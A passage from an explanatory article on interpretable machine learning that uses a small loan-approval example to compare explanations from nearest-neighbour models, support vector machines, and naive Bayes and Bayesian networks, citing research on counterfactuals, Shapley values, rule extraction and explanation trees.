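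A bank could choose the scale that best predicts its past decisions. That accuracy would be a reason to use the scale, but it is an average over many applicants. It wouldn't explain to this applicant why a difference in income should outweigh a difference in debt.

### Many features and learned distances

With more features, the nearest point can be little closer than the others. A squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature. If two points have $d$ independent features drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sum has mean $2d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{8d}$. The standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{2/d}$ times the mean, or about 82% of it with 3 features and 8% with 300. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the effect with 10,000 Euclidean distances between such points. In 300 dimensions, none is below 20 and most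 are close to 25.

The effect is noticeable with fewer features too. *Lower Bounds on Performance of Metric Tree Indexing Schemes* (2008) reports that for 10,000 random points in a 50-dimensional cube, the median distance to the nearest point is 1.97 and the average distance between two points is 2.87. The nearest point is therefore about two thirds as far away as a typical one.

A little noise is then likely to change which points are nearest, and therefore which points the explanation cites. A few points can also become the nearest neighbours of many others without being meaningfully close to them. A bank using such a model might cite the same past case to hundreds of applicants who have little in common with it.

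Real data are usually less extreme. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) points out that distances become alike more slowly when the features depend on one another, as income and debt usually do. *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021) notes that nearest-neighbour classifiers keep reasonable accuracy in high dimensions, and *The Curse Revisited* (2021) argues that neighbours can remain truthful even when noise dominates the distances. But an accurate classifier can still give a poor explanation. If a new case belongs to a cluster of past cases that all have the same label, the vote will be right whichever of them is nearest, so naming the nearest one tells the applicant less than it seems to.

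Many current systems measure distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from a text or an image. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, the system finds the stored passages nearest to a question, and a language model uses them to write its answer. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) argues that such retrieval becomes less reliable in high dimensions, whether it uses Euclidean distance or the angle between embeddings. The paper finds the same loss of contrast for four kinds of standardised data, though trained embeddings may be less affected if their features are strongly dependent. Learned distances also make explanation harder, whatever the dimension. Anyone can still check which cases were nearest, but explaining why the system treated them as near requires explaining the network.

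### Which features mattered

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that nearest-neighbour models do not explain themselves, contrary to the common view. They argue that when each case has hundreds or thousands of features, the neighbours may be too complex to read, and nobody can see which features counted. They illustrate this with a one-neighbour model that distinguishes handwritten 4s from 9s in images of 784 black or white pixels. The model correctly classifies one image as a 4 because its nearest neighbour is a 4, but changing 13 pixels changes the answer to 9. These pixels correspond to differences in the shapes of the two digits. This is a single example, and the paper doesn't test whether people understand the pixels better than the neighbours.

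Their main results concern how hard it is to compute explanations in terms of features. Besides counterfactuals, they study sufficient reasons. In the one-neighbour loan model, any income below 2.5 is a sufficient reason for refusal, because D is then nearer than A and C is nearer than B, whatever the debt. For q, neither feature is sufficient alone, since either a lower debt or a higher income could bring approval. The only sufficient reason is the pair of values, which adds no information to what q's data already contain.

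A *minimal* sufficient reason contains no unnecessary feature, while a *minimum* one has the fewest features possible. Minimal reasons for the same output may have different sizes, so a minimal reason is not always a minimum one. Barceló and colleagues prove results for Euclidean distance, city-block distance (the sum of the differences in each feature) and Hamming distance (the number of yes-or-no features on which two cases differ). In the table, "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the data when $k$ is fixed. "Hard" means that no known method achieves this in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

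| Distance | Nearest counterfactual, any k | Minimal sufficient reason, k = 1 | Minimal sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | Minimum sufficient reason, any k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| City-block | hard | fast | hard | hard |
| Hamming | hard | fast | hard | hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because the points equally far from two cases form a flat boundary. The approval region is then a collection of flat-sided pieces, and standard optimisation methods can find the nearest point in each. The number of pieces grows quickly with $k$. The 2026 revision of the paper shows that this dependence on $k$ is probably unavoidable for counterfactuals.

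With city-block distance, the boundaries bend, and finding a counterfactual is hard even with only one approved case and one refused case. The proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Here, each item is a change to a feature. Its weight is how far it moves the applicant from their real position, and its value is how much closer it brings them to the approved case relative to the refused one. Having few past cases doesn't remove the difficulty, which lies in choosing which features to change.

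For $k = 1$, a simple test shows whether some features form a sufficient reason under city-block or Hamming distance. We keep those features and copy the rest from each past case with the opposite outcome, one case at a time. If none of these hybrids changes the model's output, the features are sufficient. To test q's income, we combine it with A's debt of 1 and then with B's debt of 3. The first hybrid is nearest to A and gets approval, so the income is not sufficient. The test does not work for $k \geq 3$, because the outcome then changes only if several opposing cases are near at once.

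These results describe the worst case, and general-purpose solvers often do better. Barceló and colleagues tested only models with $k = 1$, on a 2020 laptop, using the digit images and random binary data. For city-block counterfactuals they used an existing program from *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming* (2023). In their introduction they write that explanations took under two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of cases, but in their results they claim only that computing them is practical for up to a thousand cases. Either figure would cover a small lender's files, but a large bank has far more.

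### Dividing the credit among past cases

Deletion tests identify no case as responsible when the neighbours agree. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, avoids this by also considering every smaller data set. Let $v(S)$ be the number of votes for the outcome of interest, divided by $k$, when only the cases in $S$ are available. A case's Shapley value is the average change in $v$ when it is added to the cases before it, taken over all orderings of the cases. The values add up to $v$ for the full data set, and two cases that always contribute equally get equal values.

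Computing this directly for $N$ cases means evaluating about $2^N$ subsets. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, found an exact shortcut for unweighted votes. Sort the cases from nearest (1) to farthest ($N$), and let $m_i$ be 1 if case $i$ has the outcome of interest and 0 otherwise. If $N \geq k$, the values are

$$s_N = \frac{m_N}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{m_i - m_{i+1}}{k} \cdot \frac{\min(k, i)}{i}.$$

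The algorithm starts with the farthest case and works inwards, comparing two cases that are adjacent in the ordering at each step. Swapping one for the other changes $v$ only if fewer than $k$ nearer cases are present, and the change is then $(m_i - m_{i+1})/k$. In the Shapley average, the number of nearer cases present is equally likely to be anything from 0 to $i - 1$, so the probability that it is below $k$ is $\min(k,i)/i$.

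Jia and colleagues value each case by how much it helps to predict a test case's correct label. To explain an output, we can replace that label with the output. For q's refusal with $k = 1$, the order is C, B, A, D and the values of $m$ are 1, 0, 0, 1. The calculation starts with $s_D = 1/4$. Then $s_A = 1/4 - 1/3 = -1/12$, $s_B$ is the same, and $s_C = -1/12 + 1 = 11/12$.

| Case | Effect of deleting it | Value (Jia and colleagues) | Value (Wang and Jia) |
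|---|---|---|---|
| C | reverses the refusal | 11/12 | 19/24 |
| B | none | −1/12 | −5/24 |
| A | none | −1/12 | −5/24 |
| D | none | 1/4 | 1/8 |

D gets a positive value although deleting it has no effect, because D would have produced a refusal if it had been the bank's only record. Shapley values therefore depend on data sets that the bank never used and shouldn't be read as a list of what produced this output.

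The last column shows how much the values depend on a convention. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, object that the original $v$ divides by $k$ even when fewer than $k$ cases are present. They divide by the number of votes cast and score an empty data set as a random guess, which is 1/2 for two outcomes. With $k = 1$, this changes only the empty data set's score, yet it changes every case's value. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) uses Banzhaf values, which give every subset equal weight. C's Banzhaf value would be 7/8 and D's would be 1/8.

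The computation is fast under either of the first two conventions. For each test case, the main step is sorting the $N$ past cases, which takes time proportional to $N \log N$. Jia and colleagues ran their methods on up to 10 million cases, and their exact algorithm was up to 1,000 times faster than the usual approximation by random sampling. Wang and Jia knew of no other commonly used model with an efficient exact method. If nearer neighbours get more weight, the exact method of Jia and colleagues takes time proportional to $N^k$. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) aims to reduce this time.

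### Why the past cases have their labels

Even if q accepts that C caused the refusal, q may still ask why the lender refused C. The model can't be used to answer this, because it stores C's label but not the reasons for it. C's income may have been too low, or too low for C's debt, or a clerk may have entered the wrong label. In a one-neighbour model, such an error would be enough to get q refused, and "because of C" would still be a correct explanation.

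Shapley values can help find such errors. A wrongly labelled case tends to vote against the correct outcome for the test cases around it, which lowers its value. Wang and Jia report that their version detected mislabelled cases better than the original on most of the data sets they tried. But a correct decision about an unusual applicant can also differ from all the decisions nearby. To tell the two apart, somebody has to check C's file or ask the person who made the decision.

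## What a support vector machine's equations reveal

A support vector machine also compares a new applicant with past ones. If its boundary is straight, though, we can collect all the comparisons into one weight per feature, and a lender can explain a refusal without mentioning any past case. The linear kernel is the dot product $x_i \cdot x$, so the prediction formula simplifies to

$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x) + b = w \cdot x + b, \qquad w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i,$$

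and the model approves an applicant when $f(x)$ is positive.

Training scales $w$ and $b$ so that $f$ is at least 1 for every approved case and at most −1 for every refused one. No past case then lies between the lines $f = 1$ and $f = -1$, which are $2/\lVert w \rVert$ apart, so the widest margin comes from the smallest $w$ that satisfies these conditions. On the loan data, suppose that all four cases lie exactly on the two lines:

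$$A:\ 4w_1 + w_2 + b = 1, \qquad B:\ 5w_1 + 3w_2 + b = 1,$$
$$C:\ 2w_1 + 3w_2 + b = -1, \qquad D:\ w_1 + w_2 + b = -1.$$

Subtracting D's equation from A's gives $w_1 = 2/3$. Subtracting A's from B's gives $w_2 = -1/3$, and then $b = -4/3$. These values also satisfy C's equation, so the candidate is

$$f = \frac{2 \cdot \text{income} - \text{debt} - 4}{3}.$$

To confirm that no other line leaves a wider margin, we need case weights $\alpha_i \geq 0$ that produce this $w$ and have the same total for approvals as for refusals. Christopher Burges explains why such conditions are sufficient in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (1998). The weights in the next table meet them.

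All four cases are 1.34 units from this boundary. The two simple rules that also fit the records pass much closer to some of them. "Income exceeds 2.5" comes within 0.5 of C, and "income exceeds debt by more than 1" comes within 0.71 of B and D. The wide margin comes from the training method, and the lender may well have followed one of the simple rules.

For q, $f = -1/3$, so the model refuses. A unit of income adds 2/3 to the score and a unit of debt subtracts 1/3, which means that one extra unit of income makes up for two of debt. To find the nearest point on the boundary, we move from q in the direction of $w$ until $f$ reaches zero:

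$$x' = q - \frac{f(q)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w = (3, 3) + \tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{2}{3}, -\tfrac{1}{3}\right) = (3.4,\ 2.8).$$

Any step beyond that point brings approval. If only one feature can change, q's income must rise above 3.5 or its debt must fall below 2. Both thresholds happen to match the one-neighbour model's, but the combined change would not work in that model because C would still be the nearest case.

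The weights depend on units, as nearest-neighbour distances do. If the bank records income in a unit one third the size, A and C alone determine the widest margin. Converted back to the original units, the model approves when nine times the income exceeds the debt plus 25, so one unit of income makes up for nine of debt instead of two. The bank would still refuse q, but it would give a very different account of debt's importance.

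### Support vectors as training-case explanations

The case weights give another explanation, based on the past cases that fix the boundary. A case with zero weight adds nothing to $w$, and Burges notes that removing all such cases and retraining gives the same boundary. On the loan data, at least two sets of weights produce exactly the boundary above. The table gives both sets and the effect of deleting each case and retraining.

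| Case | Weight, set 1 | Weight, set 2 | Boundary after deletion | Decision on q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5/18 | 1/6 | income = 3.5 | refused |
| B | 0 | 1/9 | same as before | refused |
| C | 1/6 | 5/18 | income = 2.5 | approved |
| D | 1/9 | 0 | same as before | refused |

The lender can use set 1 to say that A, C and D determine the boundary and B is irrelevant, or set 2 to say that B matters and D is irrelevant. Any average of the two sets also works. The four cases form a parallelogram, with $A - B + C - D = 0$, so weight can move between them without changing $w$. Burges gives a similar example with four points on a square, where the weights can be 0.25 each, or 0.5 on two points and zero on the others.

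His tutorial also compares the boundary to a stiff sheet on which each support vector pushes with a force equal to its weight, and describes those with the highest weights as the most important. In the loan example, the most important would be A in set 1 and C in set 2. Deletion gives a more stable answer because it depends only on the data. Deleting C reverses the refusal, as it does in the one-neighbour model. Deleting D changes nothing, even though set 1 gives it a positive weight. If the bank deletes both B and D, however, the boundary moves to the line where income exceeds debt by 1. Deleting a single case with zero weight therefore never moves the boundary, but deleting one with a positive weight may not move it either.

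The boundary is more dependable than the case weights. Burges and Crisp, in *Uniqueness of the SVM Solution*, prove that it is always unique when a straight line or plane can separate the classes. When the classes overlap, the usual training method still gives a unique $w$, although $b$ can occasionally vary. The usual guarantee of unique case weights fails whenever separable data have more cases than features, as lending data usually do. The weights may still be unique, but somebody should check before telling an applicant which files decided the outcome.

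Support vectors are also unusual cases, since they lie at the edge of their class, inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. A lender who shows them to an applicant may give a fair account of where the boundary came from but a poor picture of a typical approval.

### What a Gaussian kernel takes away

The Gaussian kernel measures similarity by a quantity that falls smoothly with distance:

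$$K(x, z) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - z \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The width $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. With $\sigma = 2$, training on the loan data gives weights of about 1.32 to A and C and 0.79 to B and D, with $b = 0$. The score for q is −0.27, so q is refused again. But the sum over past cases can no longer be reduced to one weight for income and one for debt. Burges explains that the machine still separates the classes with a flat boundary, but in a space of infinitely many dimensions, and that in general no single point in the original space corresponds to $w$. Each prediction therefore requires a sum over all the support vectors.

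Here that means four cases, but the number grows with the data and the overlap between classes. The similarities are also hard to interpret. C's similarity to q is 0.88 and A's is 0.54, but they are not shares of anything, and a different $\sigma$ would change them. Choosing the $\sigma$ that predicts best would not give them a meaning in lending, and the same is true of the scale in a nearest-neighbour model. The similarities would also be hard to interpret in a neural network rewritten as a kernel machine. *Adding Comprehensibility to Support Vector Machine Models Using Rule Extraction Techniques* (Martens, Baesens and colleagues, 2017), a credit-scoring study, describes the support vector machine's formula as "rather incomprehensible for humans".

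If no two past cases are identical, the Gaussian kernel guarantees a unique set of case weights, so the list of support vectors is well defined. However, the model no longer has a weight for each feature.

### Explanation vectors

A curved boundary still has a slope at every point, and for the Gaussian kernel we can calculate the slope of the score exactly:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\,K(x_i, x)\,(x_j - x_{ij}),$$

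where $x_{ij}$ is feature $j$ of past case $i$. At q, the slope is 0.85 for income and −0.21 for debt, so for small changes income counts about four times as much as debt. These figures apply only near q.

Far from the past cases, the slope can mislead. An applicant with an income of 10 and a debt of 3 gets a score of 0.04 and is approved, but the slope for income is −0.06, as if earning more counted against them. The slope is negative because every similarity shrinks towards zero as the applicant moves away from the past cases, and the score shrinks too. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, point out this problem and instead use the slope of a class probability, which they call an explanation vector.

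Since a support vector machine doesn't output probabilities, they build a stand-in that does. They relabel the past cases with the machine's outputs. The stand-in's probability of approval is the total similarity of $x$ to the cases labelled "approved", divided by its total similarity to all cases. They choose the stand-in's width, $\sigma$, so that its classifications differ from the machine's as rarely as possible, and then differentiate the probability. For the applicant with an income of 10, a stand-in with $\sigma = 2$ gives a probability of approval of about 0.99, which rises with income as it should.

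Baehrens and colleagues tested this on a machine trained to tell handwritten 2s from 8s with 100 images of 256 pixels. The machine misclassified 5% of 100 test images, and the stand-in disagreed with it on 2%. For many images, the vector showed which strokes to add or remove to turn one digit into the other, but some 8s never became 2s when the researchers followed it. Agreement on 98% of labels is weaker evidence than it looks, because two functions can agree on every label and have different slopes. As Baehrens and colleagues acknowledge, the method gives identical explanations for two classifiers that assign the same labels, even if they work differently inside.

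Their chemistry experiment is more persuasive evidence of what such vectors can reveal. It used a Gaussian process to predict whether compounds cause mutations. This Bayesian kernel method outputs probabilities, so it needs no stand-in. Across 4,512 test compounds, nine of ten substructures known to cause mutations tended to raise the predicted probability, and all five known to counteract them lowered it. Unlike a single set of weights for all compounds, the vectors also captured an established exception, that one of the harmful substructures does not cause mutations in steroids.

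An explanation vector can also be zero. If a cluster of approvals lies between two clusters of refusals, the probability of approval peaks in the middle. A case at the peak has an explanation vector of zero, even though moving it far enough either way would change its label. Baehrens and colleagues suggest using second derivatives there, which can identify the relevant feature but not a direction. Second derivatives do not help where the probability is completely flat.

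### Extracting rules

Rule extraction is meant to replace the whole machine with a list of if-then statements, whereas explanation vectors describe one case at a time. *Rule extraction from support vector machines* (Núñez, Angulo and Català, 2002) proposed a method called SVM+Prototypes that uses the support vectors directly. Once the machine is trained, the method groups the cases of each class into clusters and takes the centre of each cluster as a prototype. It draws a box or an ellipsoid around the prototype, reaching to the farthest support vector in the cluster. If the region contains a support vector or corner that belongs to the other class, the method adds a prototype and divides the cases again. Otherwise the region becomes a rule. The method stops when no region needs dividing or after a set number of rounds.

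On 12 artificial data sets, each with 160 training and 100 test cases, the machines had 7 to 37 support vectors, which the method reduced to one to six regions. The rules' error rates were at most 4 percentage points above the machines'. On the standard iris data, where the task is to identify species from four flower measurements, the average error rose from 3% for the machines to just under 5% for the rules. One rule assigned a flower to *Iris versicolor* if its petals were 2.89 to 5.17 long and 0.90 to 1.79 wide and its sepal measurements also fell within set ranges.

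These figures measure accuracy, but the rules need fidelity to explain the machine, meaning that they give the same output as the machine. On the hardest artificial data set, the machine had an error rate of 16% and the box rules 15%. If they made their mistakes on different cases, they would disagree on 31% of all cases. The study doesn't report how often they disagreed.

Other methods treat the machine as a black box and use only its outputs. The simplest is to relabel the past cases with those outputs and fit a decision tree to them. On the loan data, a tree could match the linear machine on all four cases with one rule, "approve if income exceeds 3". But it would approve an applicant with an income of 3.2 and a debt of 2.8, whom the machine rejects. The ALBA method, from *Decompositional rule extraction from support vector machines by active learning*, addresses this by generating artificial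 cases near the support vectors, where the boundary runs, and labelling them with the machine before using them to train a rule learner. The extra cases would show that debt matters. They would also make the rules longer, because rules with one threshold per feature can only follow a sloping line in steps.

Barbado, Corcho and Benjamins (2019), in *Rule Extraction in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Model Explainability*, warn that SVM+Prototypes may produce an incomprehensibly long list of rules when there are several classes. They applied rule extraction to a variant of the support vector machine that detects unusual cases, and report that the number of rules varied significantly between linear and Gaussian kernels. LIME and Shapley values avoid long lists by scoring the features of one decision. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory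 Structures* (2025) cites exact Shapley calculations for the Gaussian kernel.

### Choosing a kernel that people can read

It may be easier to start with a kernel that keeps the features apart. An additive kernel is a sum of similarities, one per feature, and the score inherits the same form:

$$K(x, z) = \sum_j K_j(x_j, z_j) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f(x) = b + \sum_j f_j(x_j), \qquad f_j(x_j) = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i K_j(x_{ij}, x_j).$$

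A person can plot each $f_j$ as a curve. Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005), in *Nomograms for visualizing support vector machines*, put these curves on a nomogram, a one-page chart with a scale for each feature. The user reads off the points for each value and adds them up, and another scale converts the total into a probability. In the linear loan machine, q gets 2 points for income and −1 for debt, and the offset of −4/3 brings the total to −1/3. Over the range of values in the records, income can change the score by 8/3 and debt by 2/3, so the income scale is four times as long.

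Van Belle, Van Calster and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining Support Vector Machines*, asked how well such a chart can represent machines with ordinary kernels. They expand the score into terms with one feature, terms with two, and a remainder with three or more, then plot the first two kinds and drop the remainder. The chart is exact for linear kernels and degree-two polynomial kernels. For other kernels, it is useful only if the remainder is small, which they check by comparing the chart's outputs with the machine's.

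Agreement between the chart and the machine ranged from 41% to 100%. It was lowest on artificial data in which each class formed a circle and a third feature was irrelevant. A Gaussian machine classified every test case correctly, but the chart matched it on only 41% of the training cases. A second Gaussian machine with a much wider kernel was just as accurate, and its chart matched it closely. On a checkerboard pattern, the chart agreed with a Gaussian machine on 56% of training cases and with a degree-four polynomial machine on 99%. On real seven-feature records of diabetes among Pima women, the chart agreed with a Gaussian machine in every case.

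Van Belle and colleagues conclude that when several settings predict equally well, the one with the wider kernel or lower degree is more likely to be explainable. But on two classes wound around each other in a spiral, only a narrow kernel predicted well, and no setting they tried gave both good predictions and a usable chart.

Recent work follows the same approach of measuring how much of a machine a readable description captures. *Interpretable Kernels* (2025) re-expresses a kernel model as a linear one in the original features. It reports how much of the kernel penalty, the term in training that discourages complicated functions, the linear version accounts for. Soto-Larrosa, Torrado and Huertas (2026), in *Structural interpretability in SVMs with truncated orthogonal polynomial kernels*, use kernels built from a finite set of polynomials $\phi_m$, which makes an exact breakdown possible:

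$$f(x) - b = \sum_m c_m \phi_m(x), \qquad \lVert f - b \rVert^2 = \sum_m c_m^2.$$

A feature's share of the fitted function, or that of a combination of features, is the sum of $c_m^2$ over the terms that involve it, divided by the sum over all terms. In the linear loan machine, income's share is 80% and debt's is 20%, since $(2/3)^2$ is four fifths of $\lVert w \rVert^2 = 5/9$. These shares describe the function as a whole, so they don't show which feature q should change.

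A single interpretability grade for all support vector machines hides most of this variation. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) gives them four out of five and says that complex kernels make them slightly less interpretable. The checkerboard result suggests that the drop can be large, since the two machines learned from the same data and differed mainly in their kernels. A linear machine with a few named features is about as easy to interpret as any model in common use, while one with a narrow Gaussian kernel and hundreds of support vectors can be nearly as opaque as a neural network.

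## What Bayesian models explain, and at what cost

Naive Bayes, the simplest Bayesian classifier, gives each feature its own contribution to the score, as an additive kernel does. Each contribution is a ratio of two probabilities, which anyone can check by counting past cases. The model is a Bayesian network with one arrow from the outcome to each feature, so it treats the features as independent of one another once the outcome is known.

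To use it on the loan data, we treat an income above 3.5 and a debt above 2 as high. A and B have high incomes and C and D have low ones, while each pair has one high debt and one low debt. Neither approved case has a low income, so plain counting would give anyone with a low income zero probability of approval. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one imaginary case to each count.

| q's feature | Share of approvals | Share of refusals | Effect on the odds of approval |
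|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/4 | (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 3/4 | × 1/3 |
| High debt | (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2 | (1 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 1/2 | × 1 |

The lender approved as many cases as it refused, so the odds of approval start at 1 to 1. Together, the two features lower the odds to 1 to 3, a probability of 0.25, so the model classifies q as a refusal.

We can list the contributions separately because of how Bayes' rule works out. Dividing the probability of approval by the probability of refusal cancels the shared denominator. Independence then turns what is left into a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

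$$\log\frac{P(+ \mid x)}{P(- \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_j \log\frac{P(x_j \mid +)}{P(x_j \mid -)}.$$

For q, the sum is $0 - 1.10 + 0 = -1.10$. An income above 3.5 would raise the probability of approval to 0.75. A lower debt would not change the probability, although it would have been enough for approval in the one-neighbour model and the linear support vector machine. The result also depends on the income cut-off. If high income started at 2.5, all four past cases would stay in the same groups, but q would move to the high group and be approved.

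Correlated features make the list misleading. Suppose the bank adds a column for take-home pay, which is high exactly when income is high. Naive Bayes multiplies q's odds by 1/3 a second time, and the probability of approval falls to 0.10, even though the bank has learned nothing new about q. The explanation would now give two reasons of equal weight. It is faithful to the model, which did multiply twice, but it counts one piece of evidence as two. A network with an extra arrow from income to take-home pay would keep the probability at 0.25, but it would be a little harder to explain because the effect of one feature would depend on another.

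### Three things to explain

In a larger network, evidence can affect the variable of interest through many other variables, and a list of multipliers is no longer enough. In *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (2002), Lacave and Díez distinguish three tasks. Explaining the evidence means finding the states of other variables that best account for the observations, such as the diseases behind a patient's symptoms. Explaining the reasoning means showing how the observations changed the probability of some outcome, as the multipliers did for q. Explaining the model means presenting what the network contains before anyone enters a case, for instance by drawing stronger relations as thicker arrows.

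### Explaining the evidence

*Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks* (Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff, 2012) compares several methods for explaining why a patient recovered, using a network with three variables: the patient's sex, whether the patient took a drug, and whether the patient recovered. Without the drug, 70% of men and 30% of women recover; with it, 60% of men and 20% of women do. We can reproduce the published scores to within 0.01 by assuming that half the patients are men, and that three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women take the drug.

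The oldest method, the most probable explanation, gives every unobserved variable a value and picks the likeliest combination $h$ given the evidence $e$:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h P(h \mid e).$$

Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, allow an explanation $x$ to leave variables out. They choose the one with the highest generalised Bayes factor, which compares how well $x$ and its alternatives predict the evidence:

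$$\mathrm{GBF}(x; e) = \frac{P(e \mid x)}{P(e \mid \text{not } x)}.$$

This score penalises irrelevant detail. Suppose $x$ makes the evidence more likely and we add a fact $y$ that makes no further difference. The numerator stays the same, but the alternatives now include cases with $x$ but without $y$, which predict the evidence just as well. The denominator therefore rises and the score falls.

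Nielsen and colleagues instead build a causal explanation tree. At each step they add the variable with the largest causal information flow to the evidence:

$$I(X \to e) = \sum_x \frac{P(x)\,P(e \mid do(x))}{P(e)} \log_2 \frac{P(e \mid do(x))}{\sum_{x'} P(x')\,P(e \mid do(x'))}.$$

In later steps, every probability in the formula also assumes interventions on the variables already in the branch. Each branch $p$ gets the label $\log_2 [P(e \mid do(p)) / P(e)]$, which is positive if setting the variables to the branch's values would make the evidence more likely. In the drug network, the flow is 0.112 for sex and 0.009 for the drug, so the tree splits on sex first.

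| Explanation of recovery | Probability given recovery | Generalised Bayes factor | Causal label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man who took the drug | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| Man who did not | 0.19 | 1.69 | 0.64 |
| Woman who did not | 0.25 | 0.56 | −0.58 |
| Man | 0.69 | 2.27 | 0.47 |
| Took the drug | 0.56 | 1.25 | −0.17 |

The most probable explanation of a recovery is that the patient is a man who took the drug. This correctly describes half of the patients who recovered, but it lists a harmful drug as a reason for recovery. Most Relevant Explanation gives only "man". The causal tree's top-ranked explanation is a man who did not take the drug, the combination most favourable to recovery.

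Nielsen and colleagues criticise an earlier version of the Bayes factor method because it also listed the drug, with a Bayes factor of 1.25. The later version drops an explanation if adding or removing details gives a higher score. "Took the drug" scores lower than "man who took the drug", which scores lower than "man". But if an analyst asked only about the drug, Most Relevant Explanation would still return it as the explanation for recovery. Patients who take the drug recover more often because most of them are men, much as the records in the earlier drug example made a harmful treatment look beneficial. The causal tree avoids this mistake because it uses the effect of giving the drug.

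A causal tree can distinguish what we observe from what we want to explain. If we know that it rained and want to know why the grass is wet, the rain can be the explanation. The most probable explanation method treats every observation as something to explain, so the rain can't be the explanation.

The causal tree picks one variable at a time, so it can miss causes that work only together. Yuan and colleagues show this with an electric circuit in which current flows although it should not. Either gate A is defective, or gate B is defective along with C or D. Both the causal tree and an earlier non-causal one select A. The generalised Bayes factor is slightly higher for B and C together (42.6) than for A (39.4). Yuan and colleagues call B and C the better explanation, but they are judging by their own score, and the two explanations are almost equally probable, at about 39% each. The score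 does handle the overlap between them well, since adding A once B and C are known to be defective has a factor of only 1.03.

Yuan and colleagues also give a good reason to distrust the most probable explanation. In their example, a man is alive after his holiday. If "hiking" is a single option, the most probable explanation is that he was healthy and went hiking. If the modeller lists 100 identical trails separately, each becomes improbable, and the most probable explanation is then that he was ill and stayed at home. The causal tree gives "healthy" in both cases. All of these comparisons use small textbook networks, and the researchers judge the results largely by whether they seem sensible.

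### Following the reasoning

Explaining a Bayesian network's reasoning means tracing how evidence affects the variable of interest. The INSITE system of the early 1990s did this by extracting chains of influence, which are paths through the network from an observation to that variable. Individual chains are easy to follow, but they become misleading when they interact.

Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, addresses this with factor arguments, which can join several paths. One example comes from a network for diagnosing lung disease. An abnormal X-ray is evidence that the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and a negative finding for tuberculosis then points to cancer. Each step uses one of the network's probability tables, $\phi$. To find the step's effect on a variable $Y$, we multiply the table by the incoming evidence $\delta_i$,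 sum over the other variables, and divide by the same sum without the evidence:

$$\mathrm{effect}(Y) = \frac{\sum \phi \prod_i \delta_i}{\sum \phi}.$$

In naive Bayes, every argument has one step, and this formula gives the multipliers we used for q. The lung cancer argument has a strength of 2.98 in natural log-odds, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by about 20.

Two arguments are independent if multiplying their separate effects gives their joint effect. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can fail. Suppose that C is true only if A and B both are, and that each of those has a 50% chance. C starts at odds of 1 to 3. Learning that A is true triples the odds, and so does learning that B is true, so treating the two arguments as independent would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, when C is in fact certain.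 The paper's method therefore presents two arguments together if separating them would cause too large an error.

These explanations are only approximate. Sevilla multiplied the starting odds by the effects of the listed arguments and compared the results with those of a standard inference algorithm on 200 random queries. In the lung network, the probabilities were off by 7.8 percentage points on average, compared with 17.2 when the evidence was ignored. In a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, the average error was 8.6 points, but one query in twenty was off by more than 37. Sevilla and colleagues later found average errors of 7 to 14 points across seven networks, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. The arguments therefore usually give the right direction of change, but they may not account for its size. Finding them also becomes computationally demanding, because the number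 of paths can grow factorially with the number of variables. Users in a medical evaluation still found the resulting texts more useful than another method's.

### Reasons that guarantee a decision

An applicant often needs to know only why the model rejected them, not how it computed 0.25. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, point out that a classifier with a threshold is a yes-or-no function of its features. They compile this function into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time. Each test leaves a smaller classifier with updated odds. If two branches lead to classifiers that make the same decisions for all values of the remaining features, the algorithm merges them. For the loan model, this removes the test for debt and leaves only the test for income.

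The diagram makes exactly the same decisions as the original model, and an algorithm can extract minimal sufficient reasons from it. Shih and colleagues give the example of a university that considers work experience, first-time application, entrance exam and grades. An applicant who meets all four criteria is admitted for three reasons: experience and good grades; experience, first-time application and a passed exam; and first-time application, a passed exam and good grades. Another applicant, who has experience and is applying for the first time, is refused because of a failed exam and poor grades.

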